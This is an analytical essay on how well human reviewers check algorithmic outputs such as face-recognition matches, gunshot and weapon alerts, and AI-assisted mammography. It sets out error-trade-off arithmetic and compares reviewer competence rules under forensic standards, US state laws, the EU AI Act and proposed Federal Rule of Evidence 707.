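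People who see an algorithm's answer before making a final decision can be less accurate than the algorithm alone. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 difficult pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw its answers, but remained 13.4 percentage points below the system's.

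Under the inequality, with *e* at 7.7%, even a reviewer who corrected every mistake would have to keep *f* below 8.3% to improve on the algorithm. The participants ended up wrong 21.1% of the time, so they must have replaced at least 14.5% of the right answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of the algorithm's mistakes.

People changed their minds most often and improved most when they had two seconds to look at the faces, mainly because their first answers were worse. They still finished at 77.6%, slightly below the 79.8% the same people reached with ten seconds. They were members of the public and could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, although a working reviewer usually can. A trained examiner with time to go back to the photographs might do considerably better.

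### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same, which gives an absurd result for gun alerts. If only ten alerts in 1,000 are real, then *e* is 99%, and a reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would cut the number of errors from 990 to ten. Those ten errors would be the real alerts, so no school would want such a reviewer.

Let *k* be how many times worse it is to spoil a right output than to leave a wrong one uncorrected. Review lowers the total cost of mistakes only if:

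*e* · *h* > *k* · (1 − *e*) · *f*

The table shows the highest tolerable *f* for a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Equal costs | Spoiling a right output is ten times worse | Leaving a wrong output is ten times worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 0.67% | 67% |
| 30% | 26% | 2.6% | No limit |

The last column is probably more realistic for a police face search, where a wrong match can put an innocent person in custody and losing a correct match may remove only one lead among several. A reviewer may be worth having in that case even if the software is more accurate overall, provided the reviewer catches wrong matches.

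For alerts, *h* is the reviewer's specificity and *f* is 1 minus their sensitivity. If 1% of gun alerts are real, a reviewer with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity does more good than harm unless missing a gun is over 1,880 times worse than sending armed police to a false alarm. If the rarity of real guns led the reviewer to dismiss half of them, the break-even ratio would drop to about 190. People will disagree about the right ratio when children's lives are at stake, but an agency that sets a pass mark has implicitly chosen one, and it would be better to write that ratio down.

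The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and any delay. It also assumes the agency knows *e* for its own cameras or photographs, which a vendor's benchmark may not provide.

### Radiologists in Sweden

People and software can work well together, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and to help them find suspicious areas.

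| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, as given by The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers, raised no more false alarms and had less reading to do. The difference in the rate of cancers between screenings could easily be chance, but the trial showed that AI did not raise the rate by more than a preset margin. Cancer was also rare in this trial, whose figures imply that fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer to find.

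This trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with volunteers, but it doesn't test the inequality. No group had its scans read by the AI alone, so the trial shows that AI helped radiologists but not whether radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of helping with detection.

A school's monitoring room would probably not do as well as the Swedish cancer screening trial. The trial's readers were radiologists, and the AI assigned some scans to a second reader. The trial also followed the women for about two years, so it could count cancers that the screening had missed. An agency that dismisses a gun alert rarely has a comparable way to learn whether the alert was real.

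### Hiding the answer, or delaying it

In blind review, the reviewer judges the evidence without seeing the algorithm's answer. In sequential review, the reviewer sees the material in stages and records a judgement at each stage before moving on. Sequential review suits fingerprint work. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a practice in which examiners finish analysing the crime-scene mark before looking at any candidate print. Otherwise, an examiner may work backwards from a clear print and find features in a smudged mark that aren't there.

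The algorithm's answer is harder to hide from someone reviewing camera alerts, because they see an image only if the software flagged it. An agency could mix in images that the software did not flag, but reviewers would have to look at them while real alerts were waiting.

People sometimes abandon a judgement even when they recorded it before seeing the system's answer. In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants always answered first. In the 774 cases where the system was wrong, they switched from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times, most often when they had been guessing. The first answer is still worth keeping because a supervisor can compare it with the final one to see whether the reviewer improves on the software or merely copies it.

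It may be better not to let reviewers revise their judgment at all. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could judge independently and a third party could combine their results with the algorithm's, much as Phillips and colleagues did by averaging the two. This suits a face search that can wait a few hours but is less practical when an officer needs an answer in two minutes, although software could do the averaging immediately.

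Asking people to disregard the algorithm's answer is easy but doesn't seem to work. Hua and colleagues report that participants in an early experiment followed onscreen labels even when told to ignore them. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tried a similar instruction in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. They used a copy of the Italian police's face search system, whose users are sometimes ordered to ignore the similarity percentages. The 180 untrained participants looked for a face in lists of 50. Among those who saw the candidates one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages were no more accurate than people who saw no percentages, though they opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons compared with 27.

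The percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The layout mattered more. When the face was not on the list, people wrongly picked someone 28% of the time from a grid, compared with about 40% when they saw the candidates one at a time or in a column of four. An agency could test a grid layout with little effort.

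Shuffling candidate lists may reduce the pull of the top position, but it also hides the useful information in the ranking. In the FBI's own test of its fingerprint system, the right print came first in well over half of searches. In the second experiment by Dror and Wertheim, examiners missed more true matches when the order was scrambled, while the third found no overall difference. The researchers did not recommend shuffled lists. The fingerprint service in *Toward better AFIS practice* is considering both shuffling and removing the scores, but it also wants more research first, and the present evidence supports that caution.

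### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can help considerably if the two work independently. Suppose two reviewers of gun alerts each confirm 95% of real alerts and 5% of wrong ones, and police respond only if both confirm. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm about 90% of real alerts and 0.25% of wrong ones. If ten in 1,000 alerts are real, the share of confirmed alerts that are real rises from 16% with one reviewer to about 78% with two. However, the pair would dismiss on average about one real gun in ten, compared with one in 20 for a single reviewer. If either reviewer could call the police alone, the pair would miss fewer real guns than a single reviewer but confirm more wrong alerts.

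The gain will be smaller in practice because hard images tend to mislead both reviewers, and smaller still if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. In the Maryland experiment, a label from a human swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer, even though 18% of them said they distrusted other people's judgement and only 8% said they distrusted a computer's. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes forensic scientists who abandoned their own earlier fingerprint matches after hearing that a previous match had been a mistake.

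An agency that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the first opinion from the second reviewer. Omnilert's procedure reveals it, because school security receives only alerts that the company's staff have already passed. The district's reviewers at Kenwood High School deserve credit for overriding the alert anyway, but the procedure made that harder than necessary.

### Tests that contain the algorithm's mistakes

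A test for alert reviewers should show them the algorithm's output as they see it at work, and some outputs should be wrong. It should also report *h* and *f* separately. If the software in a test is right 92% of the time, a reviewer who copies every answer catches none of the software's mistakes but still scores 92%, well above the average participant in the experiment by Hua and colleagues.

Unaided tests are still useful for choosing whom to train. In the experiment where Mueller and colleagues showed people only the algorithm's verdicts, accuracy without the algorithm correlated strongly with accuracy with it (*r* = 0.86). *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* also found that the people who did best with help tended to be good without it. But the algorithm in Mueller and colleagues' experiment never made a mistake, so people could score high just by deferring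 to it more often, and the results don't show who would have noticed an error.

The wrong outputs in a test should come from the software's own failures. People and algorithms tend to struggle with the same faces, so random wrong labels would probably be easier to spot than the software's real errors and would make *h* look too high. For a face search, this means drawing candidates from a database as large as the one used at work.

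Such a test is hard to build when the software makes few errors. The experiment by Hua and colleagues included only six system errors per person, too few to measure any individual's performance well. Adding more errors gives a better estimate of *h*, but reviewers then learn to distrust the system more than they would on a normal shift. This is another reason to pair a fixed test set, which can hold many of the software's errors, with occasional known items in live work, as the Australian researchers proposed for passport lists. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a possible model for the fixed set, a candidate-list test with two versions, each built around 80 passport photographs.

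Measuring *f* takes more test cases. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, *f* has to stay below 0.6%. By the formula for proficiency tests, showing this with 95% confidence would require the reviewer to check about 490 correct outputs without making any of them wrong. If the vendor updates the software, the agency will have to measure *e* again and probably retest its reviewers, because the new version will make different mistakes.

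## What professional standards and laws require of reviewers

None of the rules in this table requires an agency to test its reviewers on the software's mistakes. Some specify a degree, a period of training or a regular test. Others require "competence" or training but let the employer decide how much is enough.

| Rule | Entry education | Training time | Competency test | Proficiency test | Force |
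| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fingerprint standard, 2012 | Degree | One to two years | At the end of training | Through laboratory accreditation | Voluntary |
| FBI standards for DNA laboratories, 2020 edition | Bachelor's degree with set science courses | At least six months' laboratory experience | Before casework | Twice a year | Condition of using the national DNA database |
| Forensic code for England and Wales, 2023 | Set by the provider | Set by the provider | Required | Through accreditation | Statutory |
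| Washington State face recognition law, 2020 | None | Periodic, no set hours | None | None | Binding on state and local agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | None | None | None | None | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | "Necessary" training, no set hours | None | None | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 |

### Examiners in forensic laboratories

The Scientific Working Group on Friction Ridge Analysis, Study and Technology, a group of practitioners, produced the 2012 fingerprint standard. The experiments on fingerprint trainees give some support to a long apprenticeship, but their results differ on how soon trainees improve. A fixed training period is therefore a rough guide to when someone is ready, and the test at the end matters more.

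The working group's successor is the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, which NIST runs. According to Swofford, it has more than 800 volunteers and affiliates in 22 specialist committees, who help develop national standards. Laboratories can choose whether to adopt them. In 2009 the National Research Council recommended a new federal agency to oversee forensic science, but Congress has not created one. A national commission that advised the Attorney General on forensic policy ended in 2017, when the Justice Department did not renew its charter.

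DNA laboratories have less choice, because they must meet the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards to put profiles in the national DNA database, which they can hardly do without. A school's monitoring room doesn't depend on the FBI for anything comparable. The edition of the standards before the 2025 revision required analysts to have a science degree that included subjects such as genetics and molecular biology, to pass a competency test before casework, and to pass an external proficiency test twice a year.

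In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave statutory force to a code of practice, which took effect in October 2023. Police units and private companies that carry out activities listed in the code must show that their staff are competent, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by moving the work out of a police laboratory. The code covers a particular kind of alert review only if that review falls under a listed activity. A court can take a breach of the code into account, and the regulator can order a provider to stop work, but a breach is not in itself an offence.

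### Face reviewers and American state laws

In the United States, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group publishes voluntary guidance that separates quick review of face search results from full forensic examination and recommends more training for examiners than for reviewers. That makes sense for testimony, since an examiner may have to defend every detail of a comparison in court. But quick review isn't necessarily easier. The Australian passport staff who reviewed lists of lookalikes were no more accurate than untrained people.

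A few states have gone beyond voluntary guidance for police and other public agencies. Washington's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" before an agency uses face recognition to make decisions with legal or other serious consequences. Reviewers must have the authority to change the decision, and must be trained in what the system can and can't do and how to interpret its output. Colorado passed a similar law in 2022.

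Under this definition, a review counts as meaningful because of who does it. A reviewer who has taken the course and always agrees with the software would qualify, although their review would add nothing to the software's accuracy.

Virginia's 2022 law sets an accuracy requirement for the algorithm, not the reviewer. Police may use only face recognition software that has scored at least 98% for true positives on a relevant set of images in NIST's evaluations. That score measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is among the images searched, but not how often the software and its reviewer together name the wrong person. In the Australian experiment, passport staff got far more lists wrong than the software's benchmark score would suggest. A legislature that wanted to regulate accuracy would have to measure both rates.

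### AI literacy, before and after the omnibus

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts duties on the organisations that supply AI systems (providers) and on those that use them (deployers). A deployer is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A private company that sells a detector and has its own staff review the alerts could be both a provider and a deployer.

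Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council replaced that wording in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". The duty also covers other people who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf, which would include a contractor's reviewers. The organisation must take into account these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it. But it does not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

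That last clause makes Article 4 almost useless as a standard of accuracy. A company could train its reviewers, find that they still confirm half of the false alerts, and argue that it had complied.

According to the amending regulation, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. That reasoning is much more persuasive for a small office that uses a chatbot to draft letters than for a reviewer whose decision can send armed police to a school. Under the article, organisations must consider the context and the people affected, so a regulator could expect more of a monitoring room than of that office, though it would still have trouble insisting on a pass mark.

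According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the literacy duty began to apply on 2 February 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The softer wording took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began.

The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply with the literacy duty, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives. These may add detail, but neither body can turn the duty into a guarantee of skill unless the law changes again.

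### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Stronger duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override or stop it.

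Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to keep in mind their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which it calls automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, because people can follow a system's labels even when told to ignore them. A slide about automation bias in a training course might satisfy this requirement without affecting reviewers' decisions.

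The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record reviewers' decisions, an agency could use them to see how often each reviewer overrides the software, but it would need items with known answers to find out whether the overrides were right.

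Authority is a useful addition to the usual list of reviewer qualifications. Staff were right to cancel the Kenwood High School alert, but someone else still called the police. A European deployer with the same arrangement would have competent reviewers whose decisions had no reliable effect.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and law enforcement. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

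Even after the deadline, a system can stay in use without meeting the new requirements if its type and model were lawfully on the market beforehand and its design doesn't change significantly. The Act as passed in 2024 set a separate limit of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A police force could therefore use a face search system for several years before these rules apply to it, although frequent software updates may shorten that period if one counts as a significant change.

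### Two people for a biometric match

Under Article 14, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the competence, training and authority for the task.

How much this helps depends on whether reviewers working "separately" also judge independently. In the Sydney desk experiment, passport officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs. Two officers with that error rate, judging independently, would both accept only about 2% of them. If the second officer always went along with the first, the pair would still accept 14%. Independent checking would also increase wrong rejections. Each officer rejected 6% of the right photographs, so a pair who both had to agree would reject about 12%.

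The article does not expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. One of the Act's explanatory recitals allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic logs may be enough to record their separate checks. Such a log could record that two people pressed a button without recording whether the second looked properly at the faces.

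The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A stadium owner who lawfully used face recognition to search for offenders would need two reviewers, but a national parliament could let the police use one. Mistakes by the police generally have worse consequences, since the police can arrest someone. The police may have a better argument about urgency, but a search of recorded footage can often wait a few minutes for a second opinion.

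Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation when they search recorded material for a suspect, either in advance or within 48 hours. It must come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and can be reviewed by a court. Police don't need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, an exception that covers much ordinary detective work. They must also record each use in the case file, and may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system.

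That phrase raises the question of whether confirmation by a reviewer who defers to the software would be enough, and the article doesn't answer it. An officer who confirms a match after a real comparison adds evidence, but one who glances at the top candidate and clicks "yes" adds very little, even though a person was formally involved. A record of how often each reviewer catches mistakes planted in the software's output would help a court tell the two apart.

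### Gunshots and weapons outside the high-risk rules

The Act's strictest rules don't cover every alert that can prompt a police response. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, the high-risk law enforcement uses don't include gunshot detectors, systems that look for weapons, or software that looks for a posture suggesting that someone is holding a weapon. These systems are excluded because they detect sounds, objects or movements and do not identify or profile a person.

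This follows the logic of the Act, which is especially concerned with personal data and surveillance, but it is a poor way to decide which reviewers need to be competent. The alert at Kenwood did not rely on Taki Allen's name or face, yet he and his friends allege that officers pointed guns at them. If the same camera system ran in a European school, Article 4 would cover its reviewers, but the duty to assign competent people probably would not.

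| Alert | High-risk, on the Commission's reading? | Two reviewers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face from a security camera, searched against a database | Yes | Yes, unless the law exempts police |
| Faces grouped within the footage from one crime scene | No | No |
| Weapon on a camera | No | No |
| Sound of a gunshot | No | No |
| Marks on a bullet, searched against a database | No | No |

In the examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, searching for a face in an outside database counts as remote biometric identification, but grouping the faces in a closed set of crime-scene material does not, because it doesn't establish anyone's identity. Deciding whether two blurred faces belong to the same man may be just as hard for the reviewer in either case.

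In the bullet example, the Commission treats the search as file handling because the software measures similarity and does not evaluate how reliable the evidence is. PCAST, which looked at error rates, found in 2016 that only one suitable study supported firearms comparison. Because the Act sorts systems by what they do rather than by how often their users are wrong, it leaves out a method that scientists had singled out as poorly tested.

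It is less clear whether fingerprint searches count as remote identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count fingerprints as biometric data and set three conditions for remote identification. The system must be intended to identify a person, must do so without that person's active involvement, typically at a distance, and must compare their biometric data with a reference database. A search with a print from a burgled house seems to meet the first and third conditions. It may well meet the second, since the burglar did not offer the print, though "at a distance" describes a camera more naturally. If these searches count, two-person verification could affect fingerprint units where a second examiner now checks only some conclusions.

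This guidance is not final. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026). The European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

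### What "competence" could mean

The articles on oversight do not say what a competent reviewer must be able to do. Competence arguably requires more than attending a course, since Article 26 lists it separately from training. Article 14 also says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer who can't recognise a wrong match can do little to reduce the risk of a wrongful arrest, even if they have completed their training.

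On this reading, a deployer would need evidence that its reviewers catch the system's wrong answers without overturning too many of its correct ones. But a company could also argue that it had met its duty by following the provider's instructions and training its staff, because Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Until a court or a standards body decides, most organisations will probably prefer the second reading because it is cheaper to comply with.

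According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance tests are likely to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments that measure whether oversight works in a specific setting. One possible checklist item is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs of AI-based systems".

An auditor could confirm that requirement was met by reading a training record, but couldn't tell from the record whether the reviewer now catches the software's mistakes. The half-day face comparison course that Towler and colleagues tested could have met many requirements of this type, although it made nobody measurably better at the task. An experiment costs more than a checklist, but for face matches or gun alerts, much of the cost is building one good set of test items, which many agencies could then share.

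Technical standards or Commission guidelines could still define competence as measured performance on the kind of output the person will review. European and international bodies were working on standards for human oversight in 2025, and the omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay and to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. A single required error rate would be harder to justify, because the acceptable rate depends on how many alerts are real and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

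### Proposed Rule 707

In American courts, a machine's output can reach a jury without expert testimony. Rule 702 sets conditions for such testimony, and a 2023 amendment clarified that the party offering the expert must show that those conditions are more likely than not met, because many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. But when no expert testifies, it isn't clear that the rule applies.

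*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. To address such cases, it proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

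The committee redrafted the rule after a public consultation. The new version requires the party offering the output to show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, although a judge could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

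This would close a gap, but the expert it calls for need not be the reviewer. An engineer could explain how the search software works and its error rates, even if the officer who chose one face from a list of 50 has never taken a test. A judge might treat that choice as part of the "reliable application" of the method, but the redrafted text doesn't mention the choice, so a defence lawyer would have to make that argument.

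If the reviewer testifies as an expert, Rule 702 governs the evidence instead. Garrett and Mitchell found that judges applying that rule tend to accept training and experience as proof of skill. Rule 707 could therefore make parties call more experts without making courts any better at identifying the accurate ones.

Commenters disagreed about the first draft. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. That is true when an expert presents the analysis, but the argument doesn't address the committee's example of the witness who pressed the button. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially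 in criminal cases. A few other commenters saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice called the rule overly broad. Most commenters disliked the phrase "machine-generated", and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". The new definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. It would probably cover a face search or gunshot detector.

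The public consultation on the rule ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Furman's committee declined to advance the rule on 7 May 2026, and its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in early June. The committee then planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was over three years from taking effect at the earliest, which means mid-2029 or later.

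According to its title, the redraft covers evidence "presented at trial", so it would not apply when police stop someone because of an alert or when a suspect pleads guilty before a judge has examined the match.

### Companies that review their own alerts

Max (2023) argues in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* that the company behind ShotSpotter effectively does forensic work when its employees confirm alerts for the police and prosecutors later use the result. ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system that combines an algorithm with human reviewers. Max found that governments ran 199 of 212 accredited forensic laboratories in the United States, and that none was a publicly traded company, as SoundThinking is.

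Max leads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, which gives him or her a professional interest in challenging prosecution evidence. The search covered only laboratories that one accrediting body had assessed under the FBI's DNA standards, so the figure is weak evidence about private companies in other fields. It does fit the general pattern that American forensic standards developed around public laboratories.

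The rules in the table differ in how far they apply beyond such laboratories. Article 4 of the AI Act covers private reviewers of any AI system in the EU but requires little of them. The code in England and Wales can bind a private company if its work is on the list. Washington's law imposes duties on public agencies, which would have to pass them on to a vendor by contract. An American gunshot-detection or camera company is subject to accreditation only if it applies or a customer insists.

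## Who reviews gunshot and weapon alerts

American companies that sell gunshot detection have no accreditation rule to meet, so they can decide whom to hire as reviewers, how long to train them and whether to test them. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, has voluntarily disclosed little about these practices. Much of what outsiders know comes from criminal cases in which defence lawyers demanded the company's records.

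### From microphone to patrol car

ShotSpotter's microphones sit on light poles and similar structures, typically 15 to 20 per square mile, and record sudden loud noises. An algorithm classifies each noise and locates its source by comparing when it reached each microphone. Max explains that sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a second before another, the source was about 340 metres closer to the first. Echoes off buildings complicate the calculation, because one that arrives a tenth of a second late adds about 34 metres to the apparent distance.

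Deciding what made the noise is harder still, because firecrackers, nail guns, backfiring cars and helicopters can all resemble gunfire. Until 2011, local police and emergency dispatchers checked each possible gunshot. The company's staff now do this around the clock from centres in Washington, D.C., and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Ralph Clark, chief executive of the company that makes ShotSpotter, described the reviewers' work in WTTW News' *What's the Human Role in ShotSpotter Gunfire Detection System?* The software discards only the noises it classifies with certainty as not gunfire, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer can replay the recording from several microphones, look at the waveform (a graph of the sound's loudness over time) and see which sensors picked it up. Clark said the review takes 30 to 45 seconds, which is most of the time available, because the company aims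 to alert police less than 60 seconds after the noise.

### What counts as a gunshot

The fullest account of how reviewers decide is a confidential 19-page operations document, written in 2021 by a former police officer who supervised one of the review centres. ShotSpotter argued in court for more than a year that the document was a trade secret. According to the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, reviewers listen for the rhythm of gunfire, check whether the waveform resembles "a sideways Christmas tree", and ask whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". They may also let a compelling recording outweigh everything else.

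The certainty criterion has the same weakness PCAST found in firearms examination, where a match depended on how sure the examiner felt. A reviewer can feel certain and still be wrong. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics specialist at Montana State University who read the document, told the Associated Press that some recordings are just a series of pings, and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

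The document's section "Adopting a New York State of Mind" deals with doubtful sounds. The New York Police Department had asked the company to stop sending alerts for "probable gunfire" and to give only definite answers. Experts told the Associated Press that this guidance, combined with the time pressure, could push reviewers towards calling a sound gunfire. It could also have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who takes the demand for certainty literally would dismiss every doubtful sound. That would mean fewer false confirmations but more missed shootings. The company could find out which happens by giving reviewers ambiguous recordings whose source is known.

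The company's one change since 2021 came in June 2022, when it stopped showing reviewers how confident the algorithm was. It said it wanted them to prioritize information "more highly correlated" with accurate assessment. Hiding the rating should reduce automation bias, although the face-matching experiment by Mueller and colleagues suggests that a score can also help people notice when software is unsure. The company's stated reason implies that it has measured what makes its reviewers accurate, so it presumably has results it could publish.

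### Call-center experience preferred

The company and its staff have described the job differently over the years.

| When | What the company or its staff said |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 hearing | Prefers former soldiers, former police officers and musicians; trainees hear hundreds of gunfire recordings and visit rifle ranges |
| 2017 testimony | Two to six weeks of mentoring on the job |
| Job advertisements, 2021 and 2023 | "Excellent customer service skills" and a year's professional experience, "preferably in a call center" |
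| Company website, undated | Two months of certification training, with 99% accuracy required |

Max, who collected the 2017 testimony and the advertisements, contrasts them with the voluntary standard for fingerprint examiners, which calls for a degree and one to two years of training. The comparison is fair for evidence in a murder trial. It is weaker as a prediction of accuracy, since passport officers with years of service were no better than students at matching faces. Someone from a call centre might have an excellent ear, and their experience could be useful for quick decisions on a night shift. We can't tell from the advertisements whether they can recognise gunfire, but a test would show it.

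Max's stronger objection is that nobody independent has run such a test. Black-box studies have measured fingerprint examiners' error rates, but there is no equivalent for gunshot reviewers. The company also resists requests for its reviewers' names and qualifications, which forensic laboratories routinely disclose. When Chicago defence lawyers subpoenaed its guidelines, manuals and scientific protocols, they received only the operations document, according to the Cook County Public Defender's Office, where Max works. The company told the Associated Press that it had other "comprehensive training and operational materials" but considered them trade secrets.

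SoundThinking has tested ShotSpotter with live gunfire, but Max points out that the study measured how well the algorithm detected and located shots, not how often the system reports other noises as gunfire. The conditions were also favourable, with an unusually dense network of microphones in open car parks and playing fields on a quiet autumn night.

### What 648,332 rejections mean

In February 2022 the company gave Chicago council members figures that, according to Max, showed its reviewers had rejected 648,332 of the algorithm's gunfire classifications and affirmed 43,060 in eleven months of 2021. Those figures imply that reviewers overruled the software 94% of the time. But in the same year the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers disagreed with the software only about 10% of the time.

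These two rates almost certainly measure different things. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm never classified most of the 648,332 sounds as gunfire. According to Clark, reviewers receive every noise that the software can't rule out completely, including many that it rates as unlikely to be gunfire. If reviewers in Chicago disagreed with the algorithm on 10% of the 691,392 sounds, they did so about 69,000 times, so at least 579,000 of their rejections matched its classification.

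Max concludes from the 94% that either the algorithm is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are turning accurate results into inaccurate ones. That conclusion does not follow if the reviewers agreed with the algorithm in most of the rejections. The company could clear this up by publishing a table of the algorithm's classifications against the reviewers' decisions.

On either reading, reviewers have a great deal of power, because they chose the 6% of sounds that police heard about. They also reviewed roughly 2,070 sounds a day from one city, which takes 17 to 26 hours at 30 to 45 seconds each.

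We can't tell from the Chicago counts whether the reviewers chose well, because nobody knows which sounds were gunshots. Every row in the table below fits those counts. Each row assumes that reviewers confirm 95% of real gunshots, and only their rate of false confirmation changes.

| Other sounds that reviewers confirm as gunfire | Real gunshots among the 691,392 sounds | False alerts sent to police | Predictive value |
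| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9,400 | 34,100 | 21% |
| 1% | 38,500 | 6,500 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 44,600 | 650 | 98% |

Police records from the scene do little to narrow this down. Chicago's inspector general looked at 41,830 police responses to alerts in 2020 and part of 2021, and officers found no evidence of a gun crime in 89% of them. Max accepts that this is not a false positive rate, since someone can fire a gun and leave nothing behind. Still, the three gun models most often used in Chicago crimes eject a casing after each shot, so one would expect officers to find evidence more often than they did.

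Clark replied that the same data included about 1,100 people with gunshot wounds, 800 of whom had no matching emergency call. If that is right, it is a strong reason to worry about false dismissals, but it doesn't show how many of the other alerts were real.

### The company's claim of 99% accuracy

On its website, SoundThinking denies that its reviewers lack specialised training and certification. It says they are acoustic specialists who have passed a two-month certification course that required each of them to reach "99% accuracy" at detecting gunfire. It also says it regularly monitors their performance and provides more training when needed.

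This policy is better than most in this field because it sets a pass mark and follows it up. Two months is longer than the two to six weeks in the 2017 testimony, so the company may have lengthened the training. But "99% accuracy" could mean several things. If it means that trainees recognise 99% of gunshots, someone could pass by calling nearly every sound gunfire. If it means that 99% of all answers are correct, the result depends on the mix of sounds in the test. Someone who rejected every sound in a set with the same mix as Chicago's decisions would score 94%.

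Under the most demanding version of the company's claim, reviewers confirm 99% of gunshots and reject 99% of everything else. The Chicago counts would then imply about 6,500 false alerts in eleven months, or nearly 20 a day, making up 15% of the alerts sent to police.

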